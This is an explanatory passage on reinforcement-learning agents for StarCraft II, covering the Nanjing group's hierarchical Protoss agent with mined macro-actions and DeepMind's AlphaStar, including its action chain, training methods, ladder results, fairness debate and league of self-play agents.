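Every 8 seconds the controller picks one of two sub-policies, the base network or the battle sub-policy. If it picks the base network, the camera jumps to the agent's base, and the network chooses one macro-action per second, such as "build a pylon" (the Protoss supply building) or "train a zealot". If it picks the battle sub-policy, the camera jumps to the army, and for the next 8 seconds the sub-policy chooses whether the army attacks, retreats or waits. Pang and colleagues first centred the camera on the middle of the army, but centring it on the most injured unit worked better because an injury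 shows where a fight has just taken place.

The base network receives a list of numbers, including the agent's minerals, supply, workers, soldiers and buildings. The battle sub-policy receives these numbers and a set of simplified maps. The controller receives only some of the numbers. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the original paper, gives their share as about a third of all the features.

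The networks also learn from different rewards. Each sub-policy collects a reward rₜ after every macro-action. The controller's reward for picking that sub-policy is the sum over the interval:

r_controller = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁, with K = 8

The sub-policies' rewards were based on expert games. Liu, Pang and colleagues explain that the agent gains a point for each new unit or building until it has as many of that type as the experts had on average at the end of a game, and loses a point for each one beyond that. The targets include 16 probes (the Protoss workers), 8 pylons and 5 gateways, the buildings that produce zealots and stalkers. If the base network adds three probes and a pylon early in the game, the controller receives 4 points for that interval. If the agent already had 16 probes, the pylon would add 1 point and the probes would subtract 3, for a total of −2.

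At the end of the game, all three networks also receive a reward of 50 for a win, 0 for a tie or −50 for a loss, minus 10 for every minute played. These weights strongly favour short games. A win after 14 minutes gives a reward of 50 − 140 = −90, the same as a loss after 4 minutes.

Each network stores its observations, actions and rewards in its own buffer, and PPO updates it using only that buffer. The limit on a game is roughly 15 minutes, and in that time the sub-policies make 900 decisions between them and the controller makes about 112. The exact limit is 18,000 game frames, which at about 22 frames a second gives about 820 and 102 decisions. At 180 actions a minute, the 2017 agent would have made 2,700 decisions in 15 minutes. If the controller picks the base network in 60 of its 112 intervals, the base network gets 480 examples to learn from, the battle sub-policy 416 and the controller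 112.

### The cost of acting one at a time

While the battle sub-policy is in charge, the agent cannot order new units, so buildings finish the units already ordered and then sit idle. A zealot takes 27 seconds to produce. If the controller keeps the battle sub-policy in charge for three intervals, or 24 seconds, a gateway that has just finished a zealot loses almost enough time to produce another. With five gateways, the agent could lose more than four zealots' worth of production, unless the base network had queued more beforehand.

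Conversely, if an attack arrives just after the controller has picked the base network, the army gets no new orders for up to 8 seconds, because the Nanjing controller cannot switch until the interval ends. The interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues would remove this delay by letting the controller switch at any step.

Human players also look at one place at a time, but they can switch in well under a second. Sun and colleagues listed simultaneous action as one of the main advantages of TStarBot2's design. The Nanjing group later found that their agent won more often when it could alternate quickly between fighting and producing soldiers, and they built this ability into a three-layer successor.

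### Mining macro-actions from replays

The Nanjing group looked for macro-actions in recordings of human play, whereas Sun and colleagues had written their 165 by hand. Liu, Pang and colleagues report that experts played 30 games against the built-in AI at levels 1 to 3, using only zealots and stalkers. The researchers cut the recorded actions into 5-second fragments and searched them with PrefixSpan, an algorithm that finds frequent sequences in a large collection.

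PrefixSpan builds sequences one action at a time. It might start with "select a probe", which occurs in many fragments. It then keeps only the parts of those fragments that come after this action and searches them for actions that occur often enough. If "build a pylon" does, the pair becomes a candidate, and the search continues with what follows the pair. Because each step searches only these remainders, the algorithm doesn't have to test every possible combination.

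These are some of the most frequent sequences it found:

| Sequence | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Select a probe, send it to gather | 2,711 |
| Select the main building, train a probe | 1,421 |
| Select a probe, build a pylon | 1,298 |
| Select a probe, build a gateway | 814 |
| Select a gateway, train a zealot | 762 |
| Select a probe, build a pylon, send the probe back to gather | 659 |
| Select the main building, select the army, attack | 581 |

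The researchers then discarded duplicates, sequences that only moved the camera or repeated a selection, and sequences in which the selected unit could not carry out the command. This left the agent with dozens of macro-actions in place of hundreds of basic ones. Each macro-action includes the selection and the command, so the network no longer has to learn to select a probe before ordering a building.

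Mining replaced only some of the manual work, because someone still had to write code to carry out each macro-action. That code chose a random free spot for each new building. The search could also find only what the experts had done, and a manoeuvre that matters only against strong opponents is unlikely to turn up often in games against levels 1 to 3.

Unlike TStarBot1, the Nanjing agent had no table to rule out actions it lacked the resources for. It could choose any macro-action at any time, so it had to learn when each would work.

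An untrained agent that chose at random among the mined macro-actions won 3% of its games against level 7, and one that chose basic actions at random won none. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the agent's later success, but random play is a poor measure of how much the macro-actions helped it learn.

### From easy to hard opponents

The group trained the agent on a curriculum, a series of increasingly hard tasks. The agent played against level 2, then level 5, then level 7, each time starting with the networks learned at the previous level. An agent that started against level 7 hardly improved, presumably because it seldom won.

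The difficulty of the built-in AI does not rise evenly from level to level. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a later study by members of the same group, notes that level 3 is much harder than level 2.

Pang and colleagues trained three versions of the agent, which differed only in the battle sub-policy:

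- **Combat rule.** The battle sub-policy has a single action, which sends the army to attack a fixed series of places near the mineral fields, where enemies build their bases. The agent can learn only when to attack and what to build beforehand.
- **Combat network.** A neural network chooses whether the whole army attacks, retreats or does nothing, and picks one of eight points around the centre of the screen as the target.
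- **Mixture.** This is the combat network with one addition. When the network picks a particular target, the army attacks the fixed series of places instead.

After training against level 7, each version played 100 games at every level. The figures are win rates in per cent, and ties do not count as wins.

| Built-in AI | Combat rule | Combat network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
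| Level 2 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Level 3 | 94 | 45 | 99 |
| Level 4 | 99 | 47 | 97 |
| Level 5 | 95 | 39 | 100 |
| Level 6 | 88 | 73 | 90 |
| Level 7 | 78 | 66 | 93 |
| Level 8 | 70 | 56 | 74 |
| Level 9 | 73 | 52 | 71 |
| Level 10 | 60 | 41 | 43 |

The combat network did worse against level 3 than against level 7 because many of its games ended in ties. It would defeat the enemy army and then fail to find the last few buildings. The built-in AI sometimes surrendered in these games, but the interface gave the agent no way to accept.

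The mixture fixed this and won 93% of its games at level 7, so the best agent at that level needed a hand-written search for hidden buildings as well as a learned battle policy. But at level 10 the mixture won only 43% of its games, while the simple combat rule won 60%. None of the versions had trained against the cheating levels, 8 to 10. With 100 games each, the gap at level 10 is probably not luck, and it suggests that some of what the battle network learned against level 7 did not carry over to the hardest opponent.

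### Removing the hierarchy

The most important test of whether dividing the task helped was to remove the hierarchy but keep the macro-actions. Pang and colleagues trained one network, with no controller or sub-policies, to choose among all the macro-actions. To their surprise, it did almost as well as the hierarchical agent at level 2, but it ended up clearly worse at level 7. They concluded that the macro-actions were enough for easy opponents and that the hierarchy became useful as the problem got harder.

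This is better evidence than a comparison between the two TStarBots, because the race, the map and the macro-actions stayed the same, but it is still thin. Liu, Pang and colleagues say they ran the experiment only twice, because a full training run takes two to three days, and they did no statistical analysis.

The test also does not show which part of the hierarchy helped, because removing the hierarchy changes several things at once. The hierarchical agent commits to one kind of activity for 8 seconds, gives each network only some of the information, and rewards each sub-policy separately. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups the possible benefits of hierarchy under exploration (which experience the agent collects), credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a result) and transfer to new situations.

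Nachum, Tang and colleagues separated the first two in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push a block to a target. Hierarchical agents did well, while single-policy agents made almost no progress. They then trained a single-policy agent on experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. On three of the four tasks it did about as well as the hierarchical agent, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps. Most of the benefit of hierarchy had therefore come from better exploration. Single-policy agents also became competitive when given simpler exploration methods modelled on hierarchy.

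The same may be true in StarCraft II. A single network that starts out choosing at random among 12 macro-actions, 3 of which concern combat, would choose combat for eight seconds in a row about once in 65,000 attempts. A controller that picks at random between two sub-policies would do so half the time, so it would quickly learn what a sustained attack can achieve. The Nanjing group didn't test this explanation, and controlling a robot in a maze is much simpler than playing a full game of StarCraft II. If the explanation is right, a single network with a better way to explore might have closed the gap.

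Liu, Guo and colleagues wrote a simplified, turn-based imitation of StarCraft II that kept the main rules for costs, supply, production and required buildings. The two bases lay at opposite ends of a line, and armies moved along it one cell per turn. A single network learned to play this game and then moved to the real one, where it chose among the same mined macro-actions as the 2018 agent. It won about half its games against level 7 at first and 99% after further training. The whole process took 1.08 hours, compared with 94.5 hours for the hierarchical agent.

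So a hierarchy was not necessary for beating level 7 on Simple64. This doesn't contradict the earlier test, though, because the single network had other advantages. Its starting positions were always the same, it made a decision every two seconds instead of every second, and it had learned the basic order of play before it played the real game. The simulator also contained its designers' own knowledge, and took three programmers and one expert three days to build.

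### Swapping parts, taking turns and choosing rewards

Separate networks are practical because a developer can replace one without starting again. Pang and colleagues took the controller and base network from the combat-rule agent, which had trained against level 7, and combined them with an untrained combat network. Against level 2, this agent learned faster than one whose networks were all untrained. The comparison leaves out the time the combat-rule agent had already spent training, but a developer who has a trained agent and wants to change one part doesn't have to spend that time again.

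Using separate networks also led to non-stationarity, as it had for the Berkeley group. The Nanjing agent normally updated all its networks after every 100 games, which was usually stable against weak opponents but often unstable against strong ones. In one run with the combat network against level 7, the win rate started at 20% and did not get much beyond 40%, even after 250 rounds of updates. When the researchers then updated this agent's networks in turn, its win rate rose to 80%.

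The second run began where the first had stopped, so it shows that alternating training can help a stuck agent improve, but not how the two methods compare from the same starting point. The result is still consistent with Berkeley's, and here one of the networks trained in turn was a controller. Liu, Pang and colleagues add that alternating training needs more games. Smaller updates to all the networks at once also reduced the instability, but made learning much slower.

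The group also tested three rewards. A reward based only on the game's result worked about as well as their hand-designed one at low levels, but did poorly at level 7. The game's running score was a poor reward even at level 2, where the win rate did not always rise with the score. An agent trained to raise its score could pass up a good chance to attack the enemy base. The same score had been a poor guide for the 2017 agents.

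The hand-designed reward was therefore useful, but it also shaped the agent's strategy. With the standard reward, the agent learned to rush with zealots. When the researchers added 5 points for every stalker, it instead gathered a group of stalkers and attacked at a chosen moment. Later work by the group suggests that such guidance is not always necessary, since both the single network that had practised in the simplified game and the three-layer agent learned from wins and losses alone.

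### How far the results reach

The Nanjing agent's 93% win rate against level 7 is close to the TStarBots' results at that level, but the TStarBots played on a full-sized map with the whole range of Zerg units, while the Nanjing agent had a small map, a single base and two kinds of soldier, which all favour an early rush. Liu, Pang and colleagues later found that a larger map makes the rush harder.

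The agent had trained only against Terran. When the group tested it against the other two races without further training, it won 94% of its games against level 7 Zerg but only 45% against level 7 Protoss. It never played against people. Liu, Pang and colleagues expect it to struggle against an opponent who knew its tactics and prepared for them, as TStarBot1 struggled against humans.

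## 2019: AlphaStar decides everything with one network per race

DeepMind trained one neural network for each race. That network chooses every action in a game, including managing the economy, setting the strategy and steering the units, without a separate controller or sub-policies. The agents of 2018 had relied on macro-actions to make the game small enough to learn, while AlphaStar gives basic orders directly to its units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that reached the Grandmaster league.

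DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an earlier version won five games against each of two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. That version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and it saw all visible parts of the map in detail at once, without a camera. After seven days of training, a later prototype that had to move a camera lost to MaNa. The final version plays all three races, uses a camera and has a stricter limit on how often it can act.

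### From the game to a single order

At each step, the network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, health and position of each. It also receives a 128 × 128 map showing terrain height, what is visible and where building is possible, along with numbers such as minerals, supply and the time elapsed.

A different part of the network processes each input. The list of units goes through self-attention, which compares each unit with every other and mixes their descriptions according to their relevance to one another, so the description of a marine can reflect the two zealots next to it. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, processes the map. "Scatter connections" copy each unit's description to its place on the map, so this part of the network also has information about what stands where.

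The three results then enter an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information from one step to the next. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019) gives the LSTM's size as three layers of 384 units. Memory is useful under fog of war, since an army the agent saw a minute ago may still be approaching.

Later evidence on the value of memory is mixed. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, trained agents only to imitate human play, using an improved version of the same design. The agent without memory won 84% of its games against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat, and the one with an LSTM won 70%. An agent with a newer kind of memory, a transformer, won 89% after twice as much training. These results may not hold for the full AlphaStar, which went on to learn from its own games.

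### One order as a chain of choices

Suppose the Terran network is in the middle of a fight between marines and zealots. It builds its next order in stages:

1. **Action type.** It picks "attack" from several hundred types.
2. **Delay.** It picks how long to wait before it looks at the game again. A game step lasts 45 milliseconds, so a delay of 8 steps is 360 milliseconds.
3. **Queueing.** It chooses whether the units should obey at once or finish their current orders first.
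4. **Units.** It picks ten marines, one after another.
5. **Target.** It picks a wounded zealot. For other orders, it might pick a point on the map.

After each choice, the network adds the result to a running summary and passes that summary to the next stage. The target therefore depends on the type of order and on the units that will carry it out, unlike in the 2017 agents.

If s stands for everything the network has observed and z for a description of a strategy, the probability of the whole order a is a product:

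π(a | s, z) = π(type | s, z)
 × π(delay | type, s, z)
 × π(queue | type, delay, s, z)
 × π(units | type, delay, queue, s, z)
 × π(target | type, delay, queue, units, s, z)

The choice of units is a chain of its own, with up to 64 links:

π(units | …) = π(u₁ | …) × π(u₂ | u₁, …) × π(u₃ | u₁, u₂, …) × …

A pointer network makes these picks. It scores every entry in the list of units, picks one, and then scores them all again given that pick. Because it scores whatever is in the list, it works for an army of any size.

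The chain makes the number of possible orders manageable. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, a critique by a member of the Nanjing group, lists 564 action types, 128 delays, 2 queueing options, 512 units and a 256 × 256 grid of target points. If every order went to a single unit, a network with one output for each combination would need about five trillion outputs. Orders can go to any group of units, which raises the number of choices to about 10²⁶ at each step. With a chain, the sizes of the stages add up instead of multiplying. The network needs about 67,000 outputs, most of them for the points on the map, and it reuses the same 512 unit outputs for each unit it selects.

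The network also rules out some impossible combinations, for example by masking invalid map locations once it has chosen an action type. Liu points out that DeepMind had to write some of these rules by hand, as Sun and colleagues had done with their table of costs and prerequisites.

### Why the chain does not divide the task

Each stage chooses one part of an order, and no stage is dedicated to the economy or to combat. The output that picks ten marines for an attack may pick a barracks a moment later, if the next order is to train another marine. In the Berkeley agent, by contrast, one network always chose what to produce and another always chose where to send the army.

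Unlike a fixed set of macro-actions, the chain also does not in principle limit what an agent can do, since any set of probabilities over whole orders can be written as a product of this kind.

All the stages learn together from the same games, so AlphaStar avoids the non-stationarity that troubled the Berkeley and Nanjing agents.

AlphaStar still cannot order an attack and a new building in the same action, as TStarBot2's modules could, but it can switch between them quickly. It waits 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so it can give about 21 orders in the 8 seconds for which the Nanjing controller was committed to one sub-policy. It can therefore pull back its marines, order a supply depot and return to the fight within seconds.

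The delay resembles an option in that the network decides how long to go without making another decision. This shortens the horizon. In the human replays that Mathieu and colleagues used, an average game lasted about 11 minutes, or 15,000 game steps. Keeping only the steps at which the player acted cut this to about a twelfth, or 1,250 decisions. Unlike an option, a delay doesn't hand control to a lower policy, and the units carry on with the orders they already have.

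### Strategy borrowed from human games

Although the chain lets the network choose among 10²⁶ orders, good ones are still hard to find. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it will learn to avoid them. It would discover that aircraft are useful only if it built them and handled them well over thousands of steps, which random exploration will almost never achieve.

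AlphaStar's training draws on human games. Each network starts as an imitation of human players, and further training penalises it whenever its action probabilities drift from those of the imitation network. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

The third is the statistic z, a summary of how one human played one game. It contains the player's build order (the first 20 units and buildings) and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. In many training games, the network received a z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for following it.

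The pseudo-rewards compare build orders by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human built probe, probe, pylon, gateway and the agent built probe, pylon, gateway, the distance is 1, because adding one probe makes them match. The pseudo-rewards compare the rest of z by Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. If both players made zealots and stalkers but only the agent made an oracle (a Protoss aircraft), the distance is again 1. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the agent was not always tied to the human's plan.

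Although z resembles an order from a controller to a sub-policy, no learned policy chooses it, and the network can play without it. In the other training games, and in its games against people, the network received no z and could choose its own strategy. According to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, one network could therefore hold many strategies, with no opening imposed during the tests.

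This use of human data may explain why AlphaStar could do without a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues found that the main benefit of a hierarchy for their simulated robots was better exploration. If the same is true in StarCraft II, a network that starts from human games already has much of that benefit, because it begins with long, purposeful sequences of actions. DeepMind did not compare AlphaStar with a hierarchical agent, so this is only a plausible inference from two separate lines of work.

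### Training: imitation first

DeepMind trained the imitation networks on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. At each step a network received the same observations as the human and learned to predict the human's order, stage by stage along the chain. In 10% of cases it received an empty z, so that it also learned to play without one.

The researchers then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR. This raised the Protoss network's win rate from 87% to 96% in Protoss mirror games against the built-in Elite AI, the strongest level that does not cheat. Mathieu and colleagues later showed that the larger dataset, which included weaker players, was worth keeping. Their imitation agent won 84% of its games after learning from all players above 3,500 MMR, but only 65% after learning from just those above 6,000, because there were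 so few of those games. Training on all the players first and then on the best players' games gave 89%.

On the ladder, the imitation networks averaged 3,699 MMR, which put them above 84% of human players.

### Training: reinforcement learning

Each network then played against other agents in a training league. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for distant results. A second output, the value function V(s, z), estimated the final result from the current situation. It also used the opponent's observations, which made its estimates more accurate. Only training uses the value function, so the agent never saw through the fog of war during a real game. In a test against fixed opponents, an agent trained with this extra information won 82% of its games, compared with 22% for one trained without it.

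For each agent in training, 16,000 games ran at the same time. By the time the learner received a game, it had usually changed the network since that game was played. V-trace, an existing method, corrects for this by giving less weight to an action that the current network would choose less often:

ρ = min( π_current(a | s, z) / π_old(a | s, z), 1 )

If the old network gave an attack a probability of 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.1, the correction weight is 0.25. These weights multiply over successive steps. Twenty steps at 0.8 each give a combined weight of about 0.01, so the learner can hardly connect an action to its later consequences. The problem is worse with 10²⁶ choices, because the two networks may prefer different orders that have nearly the same effect. The researchers therefore treated the action type, the delay and the remaining choices as independent when they made the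 corrections, and updated them separately. They also left the value function's updates uncorrected, which adds some bias but makes the estimates steadier.

They added a new method, the upgoing policy update or UPGO, which reinforces good stretches of play even when a mistake follows. It works backwards through the game and computes a return G for each step t:

G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} if the next action was at least as good as expected
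G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z) otherwise

An action was at least as good as expected if its reward plus the value of the next state was no lower than the value of the state before it. The update then makes action a_t more likely in proportion to ρ·(G_t − V(s_t, z)), or less likely if that number is negative.

For example, an agent values its situation at 0.1, then sends marines round the back of an enemy army. This move raises the value to 0.2, and a well-timed attack raises it to 0.4. The agent then chases a retreating unit into a trap, and the value falls back to 0.1. There are no rewards in between. UPGO stops at the mistake and uses the value just before it, so G for the flanking move is 0.4. This is 0.3 above the starting value, so the update makes the move more likely in future. An update that compared only the start with the end would give the move no credit, because both values are 0.1.

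Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. The agent won 49% of its games with V-trace alone, 73% with the uncorrected value updates, and 82% with UPGO as well.

### The ladder test

DeepMind tested three snapshots of each network on Battle.net: the imitation network, a midpoint version after 27 days in the league, and AlphaStar Final after 44 days. The final version played 30 games with each race. These are its ratings and its wins against each race of opponent:

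| AlphaStar's race | MMR | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level. DeepMind put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

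Vinyals and colleagues report that Blizzard's matchmaking chose AlphaStar's opponents. These players, like most, had agreed to take part in the experiment, but they did not know when they were facing AlphaStar because it played from anonymous accounts. It played on four maps because Blizzard had changed the official pool of seven a few weeks earlier, and only four of the maps it had trained on remained. Each agent ran on a single consumer graphics card.

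DeepMind ended the midpoint test early, while the ratings were still rising, because the accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games. For the final test it spread the games over several accounts. This meant that it could not use the rating shown by Battle.net, so it found the rating that best explained the results under Blizzard's formula. The chance that a player rated r beats one rated r′ is approximately

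P(win) ≈ Φ( (r − r′) / 568 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with a lead of 568 points should win about 84% of the time. When DeepMind applied the method to TLO's last 200 games, it gave 6,334, against an average of 6,336 on Battle.net.

With only thirty games per race, each rating is uncertain by roughly 130 to 160 points by the same formula, which is small compared with the gap of more than 2,000 points between the final and imitation networks. The bigger limitation is that opponents met an unknown player once or twice and could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test does not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly.

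### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what they contribute. To save computing power, they used Protoss mirror games on one map, shorter training and a simpler league. They measured strength with an Elo rating on a scale where an agent that never acts scores 0. The test of human data gave the most striking results:

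| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| The same, with the statistic z as well | 1,540 |

For comparison, the built-in AI scored 418 at its easiest level and 603 at Elite. Without human data, the agent was therefore weaker than the easiest built-in opponent, even though it had the same network and action chain as the agents trained with human data. Imitation followed by free learning scored only 84 points more than imitation alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 380, presumably because it kept the agent from abandoning strategies before it had learned to play them well.

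This result changes the comparison with the 2018 agents, because both approaches gave the agent prior knowledge, though in different forms. TStarBot1 and the three-layer successor to the Nanjing agent learned from wins and losses without imitating human replays, but their macro-actions made sensible play likely from the start. AlphaStar had no macro-actions and depended on human games instead.

For the architecture, the researchers measured how often an imitation network beat the Elite AI. They added the parts one at a time, so the gain from each part depends on the order:

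| Network | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| With the choice of delay | 7% |
| With the pointer network for choosing units | 36% |
| With self-attention over the list of units | 71% |
| With scatter connections | 87% |

Two of these parts belong to the action chain, and the other two help the network relate units to each other and to the map. None is specific to macro or micro.

Playing through a camera made the task harder. An imitation network with the camera won 87% of its games against the Elite AI, compared with 96% for one without it.

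The limit on actions had a less predictable effect. With a tenth of the normal allowance, the agent's Elo fell from 1,540 to 1,145, but with half the allowance it fell by only 4 points. Doubling the allowance lowered the rating to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that an agent with more actions spends more of its training on improving small-scale fighting and less on learning varied strategies. If so, macro and micro can compete within a single network during training as well as during a game.

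The ablations did not test the decision to train a separate network for each race, but Mathieu and colleagues provide some evidence. Using AlphaStar's original design, they compared one imitation network that played all three races with three that each played one. Against the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat, the single network won 75% of its games and the specialists won 82%, so specialising by race helped somewhat, at least at the imitation stage. In the same study, AlphaStar Final was rated 2,968 Elo and the best imitation version 1,545, which shows how much the league games added.

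### Was the contest fair?

In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the system's developers, explains that fairness matters for research as well as for the players because a change to the interface can turn a game into a different problem. Chess becomes largely a matter of brute-force search without time limits, and a test of the program's efficiency with a microsecond per move. StarCraft II likewise tests strategy only if an agent cannot win on speed alone.

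DeepMind therefore limited AlphaStar to 22 separate actions in any 5 seconds. The agent also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it, on top of the waiting time it chose for itself. Its camera covered a small part of the map. Outside that area, it saw only the owner, type and position of enemy units and could not place buildings. TLO, who advised DeepMind and is an author of the 2019 paper, judged AlphaStar's control excellent but not superhuman.

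AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute with Protoss, compared with 165 for its human opponents, but its fastest bursts were well below theirs. The game calculates this measure, which leaves out repeated clicks.

Liu argues that AlphaStar still had an advantage that the average doesn't show. Humans use about half of their actions to move the camera, while AlphaStar used about a third. In its Protoss games, this left AlphaStar with about 124 effective actions a minute for everything else, 58% more than the humans' 78. Liu also calls the camera "fake", because AlphaStar could see and select its own units anywhere on the map without moving it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar could do this, and that humans can do it only less flexibly, by assigning units to groups. They say that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit this ability, because it had learned its habits from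 people.

Precision is harder to limit. AlphaStar doesn't use a mouse and never clicks on the wrong unit in a crowd. Liu describes a game in which zerglings attacked AlphaStar's workers. A human would probably have retreated, but AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled out each injured one in turn and lost none. Liu takes this as a sign that some of AlphaStar's risky strategies depended on control that people cannot match.

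A broader objection is that raw actions made AlphaStar's problem easier than the one the 2017 agents failed to solve. That year, DeepMind and Blizzard had presented the game as a challenge to be played through the screen. Liu compares the two interfaces on a small task in which a Protoss player builds up an economy at the start of a game. There are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences with screen actions, about 17 million with raw actions, and only 3 with macro-actions. An agent learned the task with raw actions but made no progress with screen actions. AlphaStar's success therefore does not show that a single network could learn to play through the screen.

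These advantages matter more for judging how well AlphaStar handled strategy than for comparing one network with several, because a hierarchical agent could use the same interface. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reported a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very good mechanics.

Liu found examples of such gaps in replays of the ladder games. In one, a Zerg player defended with lurkers, which attack from underground and are invisible without a detector. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for several minutes, but AlphaStar never built a detector, although it could have. In another game, a human placed two pylons and a cannon in a narrow space near AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar had learned to resist this kind of rush, but the unusual layout split up the workers it sent to defend, and AlphaStar lost.

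The lurker game shows a limit of the single-network design. The network had all the relevant information and controlled both the army and production, yet it did not connect its losses in battle with the need for a new unit. The design made that connection possible to learn, but training did not guarantee it. Liu attributes such failures to a lack of reasoning and planning. A few chosen replays cannot show whether a separate strategic policy would have done better.

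### General methods, human knowledge and cost

More broadly, DeepMind claimed that general-purpose learning could master a game for which others had written rules by hand. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the network suits any problem whose inputs combine images, lists and sets, and that the action chain suits any set of commands with arguments. UPGO and the other learning methods do not depend on StarCraft either. The same network design and training procedure worked for all three races, which play very differently.

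AlphaStar's developers accept two limits. Imitation requires a large collection of human examples, which many fields lack, and choosing what to include in z took knowledge of StarCraft. Liu considers these limits more serious than the developers do. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's second Go program, learned without human games, whereas AlphaStar used them to set its starting point, to reward its choice of strategy and to restrain its learning. Liu argues that the reward and the restraint also discouraged it from finding new strategies. Some evidence supports this, since AlphaStar followed one plan in 93% of the Zerg games that Liu examined, opening a second base and then attacking with ravagers (a ranged ground unit). However, the agent was far weaker in ablations without the human data, and the professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer found its style unusual enough to question how much of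 the game professionals had explored.

The method also needed many times the computing power used for the 2018 agents. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, while about 4,200 ordinary processor cores ran its games. The league trained twelve agents at once, so the whole run used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 cores. Few academic groups could repeat such an experiment. Liu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the system from its published description at a much smaller scale in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021).

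## 2019: AlphaStar's league of agents with different training roles

The networks that DeepMind entered on the ladder had trained for 44 days against other agents. An agent that plays only against itself can keep beating its previous version without becoming harder to beat overall, so DeepMind built a league, a growing population of opponents. Of the twelve agents it trained there, three were the Protoss, Terran and Zerg networks that later played on the ladder. The other nine were exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in other agents.

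### Why self-play can run in circles

In self-play, each version of an agent can beat the one before it and the agent can still end up back where it started. If a Protoss agent has learned to win with stalkers, its next version can learn to beat them with immortals, which are heavily armoured ground units. The version after that learns to beat immortals with void rays, aircraft that immortals cannot shoot at. Stalkers can shoot at aircraft, so the next version goes back to stalkers. DeepMind used these three units to illustrate the problem in October 2019, and called the loss of old skills "forgetting".

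Plain self-play works when a game is transitive. Write u(A, B) for the average result of strategy A against strategy B, so that a positive number means A usually wins. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one in which, for any three strategies,

u(A, B) > 0 and u(B, C) > 0 imply u(A, C) > 0

In a transitive game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on this assumption, and lists StarCraft among the games where cycles often arise. Yin and colleagues add that most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. In StarCraft II, a player who leaves workers idle will lose with almost any strategy, so self-play can probably teach the basics. Cycles matter more when all the opponents play competently.

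Fictitious self-play trains each new version against all earlier versions, drawn with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool of past versions starts with one that always plays rock. The best response is paper, and it remains the best after one paper version joins the pool, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. As more papers join, scissors becomes the best response, and later rock again. In the long run, each move makes up a third of the pool. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, which in a symmetric game means that no opponent can win more often than it loses against the mixture.

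The guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so the newest version may still have an exploitable strategy, such as playing only scissors in rock-paper-scissors. To benefit from the equilibrium, a developer has to enter a different member of the pool in each game or train one agent to vary its own play. DeepMind entered a different agent in each game against professional players in December 2018, and relied on agents trained to vary their own play for the ladder test.

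The Berkeley agent's pool of past copies had worked much like fictitious self-play, which DeepMind found was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II. One reason is that an agent trained for weeks beats most of its old versions nearly every time and learns little from those games.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Vinyals and colleagues replaced the equal probabilities with a rule they call prioritised fictitious self-play. The league keeps an estimate of how often each agent beats each frozen opponent. If A is the agent in training, it meets opponent B with probability

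P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate x into a weight. They used two versions of f:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p
f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

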